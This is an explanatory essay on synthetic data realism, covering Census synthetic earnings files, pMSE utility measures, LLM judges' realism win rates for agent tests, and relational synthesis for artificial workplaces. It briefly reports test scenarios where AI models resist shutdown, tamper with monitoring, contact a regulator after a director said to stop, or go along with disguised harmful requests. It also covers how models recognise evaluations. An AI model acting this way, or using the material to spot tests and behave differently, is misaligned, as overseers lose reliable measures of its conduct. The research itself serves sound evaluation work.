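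Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, ran the same analyses on the synthetic files and on the confidential one. They calculated more than 500 earnings statistics and repeated several published studies. They measured specific utility, which is how closely a particular analysis of the synthetic data reproduces the result from the confidential data. General utility is how closely the files resemble each other as a whole.

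The median difference between the synthetic and confidential results was 8% for descriptive statistics, such as averages and counts, and 24% for regressions, which estimate how one thing changes with another. Of the 94 comparable regression estimates, 79% had the same sign in both files. The statistical conclusion was the same for 63%, meaning that both files showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. Of the other 35 estimates, 31 were real relationships that did not appear in the synthetic data, only two were false discoveries, and two were significant in the wrong direction.

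These figures depend a good deal on which analyses are included. In the companion chapter *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty report that leaving out a single study of disability insurance halves the regression error to 12%. They consider their results a lower limit on the quality of future synthetic data, because the methods date from 2003 and decision trees now do better. But they work at the Census Bureau, and they mostly tested common uses of the file, so an unusual research question might well produce worse results. The Bureau urges researchers not to publish results until its staff have checked them on the confidential data.

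The confidence intervals did worse than the estimates. They were almost twice as wide as those from the confidential file, partly because they allowed for the randomness of the synthesis, but only 35% of them contained the confidential estimate. Variance formulas account for differences between copies, so they don't reflect any error that all four copies share because they came from the same model.

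### Where the synthetic file went wrong

Outliers caused many of the larger errors in the descriptive statistics. Median earnings were almost identical in the synthetic and confidential files, but averages and measures of spread differed more. Someone with an extremely high income is easy to recognise, so synthesis tends to alter such values. A few altered values can shift an average without affecting the median. Abowd and colleagues had already found wealth hard to synthesise because a few people own much more than everyone else.

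The synthetic data reproduced changes within a person's life poorly for a different reason. The Bureau modelled the amount a person earned each year, not the change from one year to the next. Suppose a worker earned 40,000 dollars one year and 41,000 the next, and the synthetic file has 43,000 and 38,000. Both synthetic amounts are within 8% of the real ones, but a rise of 1,000 dollars has become a fall of 5,000.

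The synthetic file understated the link between schooling and earnings, especially when Stanley and Totty followed the same people over time. When they compared different people, an extra year of schooling went with 10.5% higher earnings in the confidential file and 9.3% in the synthetic one. When they followed the same people, the figures were 7.7% and 4.2%. In ten estimates from more elaborate models of this type, the gains were 2% to 8% in the confidential file and close to zero in the synthetic one, where only one estimate was still positive and statistically significant.

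But the synthetic file did reproduce some results about changes over time. Among men whose birth dates made them eligible for the Vietnam draft, earnings after the draft lottery fell by 11.4% in the confidential file and 11.7% in the synthetic one. The makers of the synthetic Longitudinal Business Database avoided the problem with yearly earnings by modelling each establishment's changes directly, so the weakness comes from the choice of model rather than synthesis itself.

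The synthetic data reproduced links to outside data worst. Stanley and Totty added each state's minimum wage to both the confidential and synthetic files. Higher minimum wages went with higher pay for teenagers in the confidential file but not in the synthetic one, because the synthesis models didn't include the minimum wage. A link between two columns of the same file can also be lost if the model leaves one of them out. For example, Americans born late in the year tend to have slightly more schooling, but this pattern is missing from the synthetic data because the Bureau's model of education left out the exact date of birth.

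The disability study failed partly because it depended on yes-or-no facts, such as whether people had any earnings after they became disabled. If the synthetic file lists five dollars in earnings for someone who had none, the error in the amount is tiny, but the person is put in the wrong category. In one analysis, the effect of receiving benefits was more than ten times as large in the confidential file as in the synthetic one.

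These weaknesses matter more for an agent test than the overall accuracy suggests. The correct refund for the leaking coffee machine depended on an earlier email, a previous payment and a change of policy. A synthetic archive could match the firm's average refund within 8% and still contain no complaint in which these details fit together. Someone studying refunds would hardly notice, but the archive would lack the cases that make the agent's job difficult.

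### Fitted and invented data

Stanley and Totty could measure all these errors because the synthetic file has a confidential original. The SIPP Synthetic Beta is *fitted* synthetic data, meaning its values come from a model estimated on confidential records. Most artificial workplaces for agents consist of *invented* synthetic data. Someone writes a scenario, and a language model or a program produces the emails, tickets and policies to go with it. The imaginary bank with 698 help-desk documents and Eon's fictional company are both examples.

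Invented data can reveal little about any real firm if nobody used confidential material to write the scenario. The appliance firm could give any tester an invented complaints desk without worrying about exposing its customers' addresses or its suppliers' prices. Before sharing data fitted to its real records, the firm would have to check how much of the original a determined reader could recover.

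An invented support desk has no real counterpart, so nobody can say, for example, that its refunds are within 8% of the true figures. A reader who finds the desk convincing is judging only that such a firm could exist. The reader can't tell from that whether real customers write emails this long, how often those customers complain twice about the same fault, or how many tickets contradict each other.

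Researchers with suitable real data can check invented data against it after the fact. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) had 15 language models generate survey data and compared the results with seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern. To do the same for a synthetic workplace, an evaluator would need a real firm's mailbox and ticket system, which firms keep closed.

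Building several invented desks shows how much an agent's results vary between them, but it doesn't solve this problem, because desks written by the same language model may share the same patterns. For example, staff at every desk might write their ticket notes in complete sentences and close each ticket on time. An agent that does equally well on all of them could still fail at a firm where half the notes are written in abbreviations.

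An evaluator can use an invented desk to find out which of two agents makes fewer mistakes there, and why. To estimate how often either agent would make those mistakes at a particular firm, the evaluator needs a measured connection between the desk and that firm's records. Even when the desk is fitted to those records, the estimate is no more reliable than the custodian's checks on the features the task depends on, such as repeat complaints and earlier payments.

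## Measuring realism with a judge that tries to tell real from synthetic

Stanley and Totty's comparisons of earnings statistics measured specific utility, so each result holds only for the analysis they compared. Agencies seldom know in advance how researchers will use a synthetic file, so they also want a measure of general utility, which is how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones overall. One way to measure this is to mix the two sets of records and test whether a program can tell them apart. People who test AI agents use nearly the same method, with a language model as the judge.

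### Training a classifier to find the synthetic records

Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2017), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, adapted an older measure for this purpose. The custodian puts all the records into one table and marks each row as real or synthetic. It then trains a classifier, a program that learns to predict the mark from the other columns. For row $i$, the classifier gives a probability $\hat p_i$ that the row is synthetic, called the propensity score. If a share $c$ of the $N$ rows is synthetic, a classifier that has found nothing useful gives every row the score $c$. The *propensity-score mean squared error*, or pMSE, is the average squared distance from that value:

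$$\text{pMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2$$

Suppose the appliance firm mixes 100 real transcripts from its complaints desk with 100 synthetic ones, so that $c = 0.5$. If the classifier scores every real transcript 0.1 and every synthetic one 0.9, each score is 0.4 away from 0.5, and the pMSE is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The pMSE would be 0 if the classifier couldn't tell the transcripts apart and scored them all 0.5, and it would reach its maximum of 0.25 if the classifier scored every real transcript 0 and every synthetic one 1.

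### How much difference chance produces

A pMSE of exactly 0 usually means that the synthetic records are copies of the real ones, which would not protect anyone's privacy, or that the classifier has learned nothing. Even if the synthesis model is exactly right, the values it draws will differ from the real ones by chance, and the classifier will pick up some of the differences. The custodian therefore has to know what pMSE a correct synthesis would produce.

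Snoke and colleagues work this out for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. With one feature, such as the length of the customer's first email, the pMSE is approximately $c^2(1-c)^2 d^2/V$. Here $d$ is the difference between the average lengths in the two sets, and $V$ is the variance of the length. If the synthetic emails come from a correct model of the real ones, their average differs from the real average only because the custodian drew a limited number of them, $cN$. On average, $d^2$ is then $V/(cN)$, so one feature contributes $c(1-c)^2/N$. A classifier with $k$ parameters, one of them a constant, has $k-1$ features, which gives the published formula:

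$$E[\text{pMSE}] = \frac{(k-1)(1-c)^2c}{N}$$

With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, this becomes $(k-1)/(8N)$. Snoke and colleagues checked the formula on 5,000 simulated real records and 5,000 synthetic ones, with 55 features. It gives 0.00069, and the averages over 1,000 correct syntheses were between 0.00068 and 0.00070. They recommend reporting the actual pMSE divided by this chance value, so that a correct synthesis scores about 1.

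The ratio can expose faults that are easy to miss in the raw number. Suppose 30 of the firm's 100 real transcripts mention an earlier complaint, but only 10 of the 100 synthetic ones do, and the classifier uses nothing else. Of the 40 transcripts with an earlier complaint, 10 are synthetic, so each gets a score of 0.25. Of the other 160, 90 are synthetic, so each gets 0.56. The pMSE is only 0.016, which is close to a perfect 0 but 25 times the chance value of $1/(8 \times 200) = 0.0006$.

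The formula assumes that the custodian fitted the synthetic data to the same real records it now compares them with. An invented complaints desk is not fitted to the real transcripts, so both sets vary by chance, which doubles the chance value to $(k-1)/(4N)$ for sets of equal size. Snoke and colleagues derive the same doubling for two synthetic copies made independently from one original. An evaluator who used their main formula on an invented environment would judge it too harshly. With the doubled chance value, the ratio in the example would be 12.5, which is still poor. With 20 features instead of one, chance alone would produce a pMSE of about 0.025, more than the 0.016 that revealed the missing complaints.

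*Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2017) gives a version for tables of counts. Its authors advise the staff of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census records over several decades. If a classifier gives every cell of a table its own score, the pMSE multiplied by $8N$ equals an established statistic that compares the real and synthetic counts cell by cell. The calculation with earlier complaints is an example with two cells. Raab and colleagues found this version the most practical for the staff because researchers who request synthetic data usually know which tables they want long before they know which models they will fit, and because the staff can look up which cells caused a poor total.

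### The realism win rate

An evaluator of AI agents can use a language model as the judge in place of the classifier. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, extended the paired comparisons that Souly and colleagues had used. The judge reads one transcript from a test and one from real use. The prompt states that one is synthetic, and the judge picks the more realistic of the two. Each test transcript is compared with every real transcript in a set, and its realism win rate is the share of those comparisons it wins. If a transcript from the invented complaints desk beats 5 of 25 real transcripts, its win rate is 20%. The rate for a whole environment is the average over its transcripts. If the judge can only guess, that rate is 50%.

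Kissane and colleagues wanted to avoid the weaknesses of two simpler measures. Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any suspicion it doesn't state. Asking a judge to rate transcripts one at a time from 0 to 10 depends on how well calibrated models are on this question, which nobody knows. In their data, these ratings clustered around a few values, while win rates varied smoothly enough to show small improvements. They also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but dropped this partly because the judge could pick whichever transcript stood out, for example the longest.

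As a check, they applied all three measures to audits run before and after giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the other two measures also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for all three, which weakens the support their agreement provides.

The win rate is closely related to AUROC, the usual score for how well models recognise tests. Suppose the judge gives each transcript one fixed score for how much it looks like a test, and in each pair calls the higher-scoring transcript the test. An evaluator could use the same scores to classify transcripts individually, calling any that score above a threshold a test. Lowering the threshold catches more tests but also flags more real transcripts by mistake. The *ROC curve* plots the share of tests caught against the share of real transcripts wrongly flagged as the threshold falls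 from the highest score to the lowest, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

Take three tests with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three real transcripts with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Each time the threshold passes a real transcript, the curve moves one third to the right, at a height equal to the share of tests with higher scores. That share is 2/3 at the real transcript with 0.6 and 1 at the other two, so the area is $(2/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 8/9$. Counting pairs gives the same number. In eight of the nine possible pairs, the test has the higher score and the judge identifies it correctly. Only the test with 0.4 passes for real, when the judge compares it with the real transcript at 0.6, so the win rate is 1/9. In general,

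$$\text{win rate} = P(s_{\text{test}} < s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}}) = 1 - \text{AUROC},$$

where $s$ is the score, and ties count half because the judge has to guess. The AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 that Li and colleagues measured with EvalDetectBench would thus correspond to win rates between 24% and 11%.

Unlike the pMSE, both of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. If a judge gave every real transcript 0.49 and every test 0.51, the win rate would be 0% and the pMSE only 0.0001. Li and colleagues chose AUROC for this reason. A question that mentions evaluations may lead a judge to rate every transcript as more likely to be a test, but if all the scores rise equally, their order stays the same. Using AUROC doesn't help if the question raises some scores more than others.

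The statisticians' classifier is better than a language model at finding flaws in the data, because it learns from the records themselves. It can learn, for example, that every synthetic refund ends in a zero. A language model without such training relies on its general idea of what tests look like, and may miss a pattern that only shows up across a hundred transcripts. But the agent under test has the same limitation, since it usually sees one case at a time, so the language model is better at predicting what the agent will identify as synthetic.

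### When the judge contradicts itself

The equation between the win rate and AUROC holds only if a transcript's score doesn't depend on what the judge compares it with or on which transcript comes first. Menon (2026) tested this with ten transcripts from simulated audits, five about resisting a shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared each transcript with ten real conversations, in both orders and three times.

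Both judges found a test transcript more realistic when it came second. The order changed Sonnet's win rates by 30 to 43 percentage points and Opus's by 7 to 9. In one case, Sonnet wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but took it for genuine research work when it came second.

Menon also had the judges rate every transcript separately, from 0 to 10. No test transcript had a higher average rating than any of the real conversations, so a consistent judge would have produced a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with both orders counted equally, Sonnet's win rates were 28% to 45% and Opus's were 4.4% to 7%.

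Counting both orders equally doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a judge recognises the test in 60% of pairs and always picks the second transcript as real in the other 40%. The test then wins 40% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first, an average of 20%. By this reasoning, order effects of 30 to 43 points would add 15 to 21 points to Sonnet's win rates. That leaves part of Sonnet's gap unexplained, so the presence of another transcript must have influenced the judge in other ways. For Opus, order could account for most of the gap.

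The experiment was small and used only two judges, both from Anthropic and now outdated. But one of them, Sonnet 4.5, was also Kissane and colleagues' main judge, so their 32.8% shouldn't count as about two thirds of the way to full realism. The increase from 4.6% is better evidence, because the judge and the real transcripts stayed the same.

Newer judges are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed the judge each pair in both orders. Ordinary Petri audits had win rates of 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. When the win rate averaged over both orders is 2%, the rates for the two orders can differ by at most 4 points, but order could still account for all of the wins.

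The judge's comparisons also contradicted each other. In one test, 50 real coding tasks were recreated in two ways, with ordinary Petri and with a version that ran the tested model inside a real coding program. The judge preferred ordinary Petri's recreations to the original transcripts 15.8% of the time, slightly more often than it preferred the other version's (13.6%). But when it compared the two recreations directly, it preferred the one made with the real coding program in 59.2% of pairs.

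In 13 of 250 comparisons of individual tasks, no set of scores could explain the judge's choices, although consistent scores could still produce averages like these. The judge ranked the original above the newer version and the newer version above ordinary Petri, in both orders each time, but it also ranked ordinary Petri above the original in one of the two orders. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that realism may not be a single quantity, since one transcript may have the more convincing user and another the more convincing tool replies.

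It isn't clear whether evaluators should ask the judge to rate each transcript separately or to compare a real one with a synthetic one. An agent at work has no real transcript to compare against, which favours separate ratings. But separate ratings have no fixed reference point, which is why Kissane and colleagues turned to pairs. For pairs, Menon recommends balancing the order in which the two transcripts appear and using the win rate along with other measures.

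### Weak judges and unsuitable comparisons

When a judge can't tell a synthetic test from a real one, the test may be realistic or the judge may be poor. Snoke and colleagues show how a classifier can miss a serious fault. They used three methods to make synthetic versions of a Scottish health survey of 8,721 people. One method drew each column separately, which destroyed the relationships between columns such as age and illness. A logistic regression that used only single columns gave this file a ratio of 1.30 (higher is worse), hardly worse than the 1.15 and 1.19 of the two serious methods. When the classifier could also use combinations of two columns, the file's ratio rose to 18.5, while the best method scored 1.05. A classifier that is given only one table at a time misses faulty links between tables in the same way.

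*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for agent transcripts. A tool for writing natural user messages raised the win rate of the first message, but not that of whole audits. A convincing first message doesn't help if the rest of the conversation develops artificially.

Classifiers can also be too flexible. A decision tree with almost as many branches as there are records can memorise which records are synthetic. It then produces large differences even between two sets from the same source, which raises the chance value of the pMSE to as much as 0.125. Since the pMSE can't exceed 0.25, its ratio to that chance value stays below about 2 however bad the synthesis is.

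Language models differ greatly in how well they judge realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues had models judge audits of themselves, all run by the same auditor. The win rate was 66% with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. Synthetic transcripts can't be more real than real ones, so Haiku's figure mainly reflects its poor judgement. Evaluators should use a judge at least as capable as the agent under test, because the agent may notice what a weaker judge misses.

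A judge's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two sets of practical tasks. It almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the likely motive for the interaction, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. They therefore choose the best questions separately for each judge. Using one fixed set for all judges can lower a judge's AUROC by up to 0.08, which would make the tests look more realistic than they are.

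The real transcripts can also be unsuitable. Kissane and colleagues used one set of 25 coding sessions, all from the first author, and another of 30 transcripts from three sources. Comparing each of 50 audits with each of the 25 sessions gives 1,250 verdicts, but these still depend on one programmer's habits. If the real sessions are all harmless and the tests all tempt the agent to misbehave, the judge can also identify the test by its subject.

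Differences between AI models can mislead the judge in the same way. Li and colleagues attribute 11.25% of the variation in judges' scores for real transcripts to which model took part in the conversation. They had the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation, but this hardly reduced the effect. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge.

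Judges also mistake real transcripts for tests. Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes confident that real coding sessions were tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave it pairs of real transcripts, harmful requests from a public chat collection consistently lost to everything else, and ordinary coding sessions won most often. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. On the complaints desk, the same bias might make a real email from a customer who threatens the staff lose to a polite one. An exact replica of the threatening email would then get a low win rate despite being realistic.

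A 50% win rate is often the wrong target for synthetic sessions, because even real sessions may not win half their comparisons with other real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured a more suitable baseline. An AI auditor continued real coding sessions, and a judge compared the results with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those 30 contained known misbehaviour, so the judge couldn't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test. The continued sessions won 42% of the time, close to the 43% for their unaltered originals. Audits that the auditor invented from scratch won 29%, which is 14 points below the real baseline rather than the 21 points implied by a 50% target. Cutting the transcripts to equal length made no difference to the comparison.

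The result for the continued sessions is less impressive than it looks, because much of each transcript was real. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also written the continuations, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. The 90 continued sessions came from only ten originals, and 92% of the variation in their win rates depended on the original, so Lim and Neo calculated their margin of error from ten sessions instead of 90. The true difference between the continuations and their originals is probably between −4 and +1.5 points.

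### A good score with the wrong failure rate

Even a strong judge with suitable real transcripts measures only general utility. Snoke and colleagues synthesised 40,857 household records from the 1901 census of Edinburgh and found that the best synthetic file overall wasn't the best for every analysis. A method based on decision trees had the best general score. But in an analysis of who had a disability, its confidence intervals overlapped with the real ones by only 0.45 on average, where 1 means identical intervals. A crude method that assumed bell curves reached 0.87, although it had created households with a negative number of rooms. The crude method did well because its model for disability was very similar to the analysis. In an analysis of the number of rooms, the decision trees did better, scoring 0.68 against the crude method's 0.57.

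Making an agent test more realistic can change what it measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues investigated why repeated criticism of the auditor's moves lowered measured misbehaviour in GPT-5.5 but raised it in other models. In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station. In the original audit, GPT-5.5 found that the station was exceeding its limits and that managers were reporting false figures. It alerted the regulator, and did so again after a director told it to stop. In the more realistic version, the station broke no limit and the manager could be reached, so GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the proper channel.

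Across about 149 scenarios, GPT-5.5 took marked action that nobody had asked for in 5 of the realistic audits, down from 13. Sonnet 4.6 went along with something harmful that looked legitimate in 19, up from 4. The realistic audits had fewer emergencies and more harmful requests disguised as routine work. The win rates don't show which of these numbers are closer to the models' behaviour in real use, because that depends on how often such situations occur there.

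The complaints desk example shows how large the error may be. Suppose 4% of the firm's real complaints involve an earlier payment, compared with 12% at the synthetic desk, and the two desks are otherwise identical. The agent mishandles half of these cases and 2% of all others. Its failure rate is $0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.02 = 3.9\%$ at the firm and 7.8% in the test. Yet even a judge that made the best possible use of this difference would mistake the test transcript for the real one in 46% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic desk would therefore score as almost perfectly realistic while giving a failure rate about twice the real one.

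A test can also be accurate when the judge easily spots the synthetic data. If every synthetic ticket had a timestamp ending in two zeros, a judge could identify all of them, and the win rate would be 0%. But if the agent ignored timestamps, its failure rate in the test could still exactly match its failure rate on real tickets.

A specific measure of realism for an agent test is whether a behaviour occurs as often in the test as in real use. Developers can check this after a release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that its forecasts got the direction of change right for 12 of 13 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

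An outside evaluator needs the custodian's help, because only the custodian can count failures in real work. The appliance firm could have its staff review 500 randomly chosen complaints the agent has handled, using the full records so they can notice emails the agent never opened. If the true failure rate is 3.9%, they would find about 20 failures, and their estimate of the rate would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the test's 7.8% is too high. A review of 500 would probably find no cases of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 complaints. To estimate that rate, the firm would have to check tens of thousands of complaints.

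## Keeping a synthetic organisation consistent across linked records

A judge that reads one transcript at a time can miss faults that only appear when records are compared. On a synthetic complaints desk, an agent might find a customer's email about a leaking coffee machine, an order for the machine and a staff note about a €40 payment. Each could pass for real on its own, but the order may be dated a week after the complaint, the payment may belong to a customer who bought a kettle, and the colleague who signed the note may not have joined the firm when it was written. The agent would soon find such contradictions, because its job is largely to check records against each other.

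*Relational synthesis* means producing artificial data in several linked tables while keeping the links believable. For example, a firm's customer table has one row per customer, with a customer number, and each row of its ticket table includes the number of the customer who wrote in. The customer table is the *parent* and the ticket table is the *child*. *Finding Connections* (2026) describes a person in linked tables as a set of related items, whereas in a single table each person is one row.

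Making every ticket point to an existing customer is easy. All the methods compared in *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) handled a similar task, linking every camera sighting to someone on a list of people allowed into a building. Getting the content right is harder, even within one row. Some of the paper's synthetic census records had a diploma that didn't match the years of schooling, although the two columns record the same fact and only 16 pairs are valid. The usual scores, which measure the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns, did not reveal these mismatches.

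### Households with believable members

Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish data on households. A file can have the right mix of ages and still list a 30-year-old as the mother of a 35-year-old. The best-known synthetic products of the time, including the SIPP Synthetic Beta, modelled people one by one. Hu, Reiter and Wang (2014), in *Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Modeling and Generating Synthetic Versions*, built a model that generates a whole household together:

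1. The program draws a household type. The types have no names, because the model forms them by grouping similar households.
2. Given the type, it draws facts about the household, such as its size and whether the family rents its home.
3. For each member, it draws a type of person, with chances that depend on the type of household.
4. Given both types, it draws the member's age, sex, race and other characteristics.

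Members resemble one another because they share a household type. If $\pi_g$ is the share of households of type $g$, and $p_g$ is the chance that a member of such a household has some characteristic, then the chance that two members of a household both have it is

$$\sum_g \pi_g\, p_g^2$$

If two household types are equally common, with $p_g = 0.9$ in one and $0.1$ in the other, half of the population has the characteristic. Two people drawn separately would then match (both have it or both lack it) 50% of the time, compared with $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ for two members of the same household.

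To test the model, Hu and colleagues took 308,769 households from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and treated them as the whole population. They fitted the model to a random 10,000 of these households and generated five synthetic copies. Many relations within households survived. For example, 29.1% of the households in the population have two workers, and the 95% interval from the synthetic data ran from 28.9% to 30.9%. The model did worst on the share of households whose members all have the same race:

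| Household size | Population | Synthetic, with household types | Synthetic, people drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.8% | 84.7–86.8% | 64.8–67.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 80.3–84.5% | 34.9–40.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 73.0–81.7% | 18.3–27.7% |

Household types restored most of the pattern, but the results were less accurate for larger households. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the sample, which contained 5,421 households of two people and only 478 of four. When they fitted the model to 50,000 households, the interval for four people rose to 82.6–85.8%. The model's structure probably contributes too, because the program draws members independently within a household type, so each additional member adds another chance of a mismatch. In the example with two types, the share of households whose members all match falls from 82% for two people to 66% for four, while in the real population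 the share of same-race households falls by only about four points.

Cases in a firm's files vary in size, as households do. A complaint may involve one email and one order, while a long dispute may involve six emails, two payments and a change of policy. Long disputes are rarer and contain more links that can go wrong, so a model fitted to the files would probably reproduce these disputes worst.

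### Ruling out the impossible

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues added each person's relationship to the head of the household. This creates many structural zeros, which are combinations that cannot occur, because every household must have exactly one head, the head must be at least 16, and children must be younger than their parents.

Enforcing such rules by fitting the model without them and then deleting every impossible household it generates distorts the mix of households that remain. The head's spouse is present in 66.7% of households in the population, but the interval from the synthetic data after deletion was 39.8% to 42.2%. The share of households with only one parent was 18.6% in the population and more than 41% in the synthetic data.

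Hu and colleagues therefore built the rules into the fitting. In each round, their program simulates households until it has as many possible ones as the real sample, keeping the impossible ones drawn along the way. It then refits the model to the real and impossible households together. Because the model describes both groups, the households left after removing the impossible ones resemble the real sample. With this method, the interval for the share of households with a spouse was 63.0% to 65.8%, close to the true figure. The method needed more computing time because the program had to handle roughly 800,000 impossible households alongside 10,000 real ones.

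Discarding cases whose records contradict each other can also make a synthetic workplace easier than the evaluator intended. Suppose a language model writes 100 disputed refunds and 100 simple repairs for the complaints desk, and a checker removes the contradictory cases. The disputed refunds involve more records, so perhaps 60 of them fail the check, compared with 10 of the repairs. Disputed refunds then fall from 50% to 31% of the cases, and the ones that remain are probably the simplest.

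### A discriminator that counts the tickets

To find synthetic records in linked tables, a classifier needs more than the columns of one table. In SyntheRela, the benchmark from *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data*, Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj (2024) first add a summary of the child rows to each parent row: the number of child rows, the average of each numeric column and the number of different categories. They then train XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell real parent rows from synthetic ones, and measure the classifier's accuracy on rows it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

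Suppose 500 of the appliance firm's 1,000 real customers have never opened a ticket and the other 500 have opened ten each, while each of 1,000 synthetic customers has opened five. Both files contain 5,000 tickets, and if the tickets themselves are well made, neither the customer table nor the ticket table looks wrong by itself. But once each customer's row includes the number of tickets, every synthetic customer can be identified, because all of them have five tickets and no real customer does.

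The classifier must be able to learn this rule. A logistic regression on the ticket count can only produce scores that rise or fall steadily with the count. Because both files average five tickets, neither direction separates them, and the regression gives every customer a score of 0.5. The pMSE, the measure of general utility based on these scores, would be 0 and suggest a perfect synthesis. With a decision tree, it would be 0.25, the worst possible value.

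An older test copies each customer's details into all of their ticket rows and trains the classifier on those rows. Ten tickets from one customer then share an address and age, so the classifier can recognise the customer instead of learning what synthetic data look like. Hudovernik and colleagues reject this test because its accuracy can exceed 50% even when both files come from the same source. Their summaries avoid the problem by keeping one row per customer.

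Six synthesis tools were run on six public databases, although not every tool could handle every database. The discriminator detected every synthetic parent table in all three repetitions, except for one table in one run. Two generators from the company Gretel had passed a simpler test, which compares only the numbers of child rows, on every database they could handle. These generators had given the parent rows the right number of child rows but not the right contents.

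In a database of films and their ratings, the classifier correctly identified 83% of the films as real or synthetic even when the best tool had generated the synthetic data. This was partly because the average ratings of the synthetic films clustered around 3.5, while those of the real films varied more. A tool can produce believable individual ratings without reproducing the difference in ratings between good and bad films. In a synthetic complaints desk, the same fault would produce a normal number of angry emails but no customer who is angry every time.

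Newer methods are much better. In *Graph Conditional Flow Matching for Relational Data Generation*, Scassola, Saccani and Bortolussi (2025) reduced the discriminator's accuracy to between 51% and 73% on six databases, compared with almost 100% for some older tools. Their model generates all the tables at once, and each record can depend on the records linked to it. When they removed that dependence, the discriminator's accuracy rose on five of the six databases, to as much as 91%. But the model takes its links from the real data, either by keeping the real pattern or by resampling groups of linked records from it, so the number of tickets per customer would be right because it came from real customers. Scassola and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a privacy problem.

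The summaries also discard the order of events. Suppose real customers write a short first email and a long, angry second one, and synthetic customers do the reverse. Each customer still has two emails of the same average length, so the added columns match, but someone reading the emails would notice the difference at once. Gupta and Dey (2026), in *Beyond Marginals*, write that there is still no unified framework for evaluating linked tables, and propose one that combines six kinds of checks, including the links between tables, privacy and unusual cases.

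All these methods need a real database to learn from or compare with. They also produce tables, while an agent at work has to read emails and policy memos as well.

### Letting the records follow from events

Several recent artificial companies instead use a program that simulates events in the firm and generates the records from them, so the records agree because they come from the same events. For example, when the appliance firm shortens its refund limit on 12 May, that one event would change the policy document, trigger a memo to the staff and apply the new limit to every ticket decided from then on.

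In *OrgForge*, Flynt (2026) had a language model write five documents about each of ten technical incidents, working from a short brief. When the model wrote each document separately, the documents' agreement on names, components and ticket numbers was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could see the documents it had already written, agreement rose to 0.85, but the documents' agreement with the facts in the brief hardly changed, at 0.53 and 0.54. If an early document contained an invented cause for the incident, the later ones repeated it, which Flynt calls *consistent hallucination*.

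In the OrgForge simulator, a program decides all the facts and inserts them into the prompts, and the language model only writes the prose. Its documents scored above 0.99 on both measures, higher than the others. This lead is hard to interpret because Flynt checked the names in OrgForge's documents against the simulator's log, but checked the names in the other documents against each other. The comparison between the two methods that use only a language model doesn't have this problem, and it shows that documents can agree with one another and still be wrong.

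### A coffee shop in four stages

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses event simulation to build whole databases. The system, developed at Google, produces a company's databases, its documents, a catalogue describing both, and questions for an agent with the correct answers. In the main example, which covers 14 days at a coffee shop, the user describes the shop and asks for two difficulties: a table whose columns change over time and a business rule that appears only in a document.

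In the first stage, a language model proposes types of events. *Routine events*, such as the day's sales, recur and fill the tables. *Disruption events* change how the business works. For example, on Day 3 the shop upgrades its menu and starts recording each customer's choice of milk, and on Day 10 it introduces a policy on free drinks for staff. The user can edit the proposals before anything runs. The event types also have to fit together. If the shop's opening event defines five drinks and the sales event includes twelve, the records will contradict each other. A menu upgrade after the last day of sales would have no effect.

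The second stage turns each event type into a program built from a set of twelve permitted operations, such as creating a table, adding rows or writing a document. The language model writes the text and invents values, but it can change the company only through these operations. Each operation declares which tables and documents it uses, so the system can check in advance that a sale will refer to an existing drink and that two programs refer to the same table.

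The third stage places the events on a calendar and runs them in order. A language model proposes the times, and a solver moves any that would break a rule about the order of events. On Day 3, the program saves a copy of the old sales table, adds a column for milk to the current table and writes a memo about the new menu. Sales from the first two days have no entry in the milk column. From Day 10, staff drinks appear as sales of $0, and a second memo explains why. A log hidden from the agent records every operation with its date and inputs.

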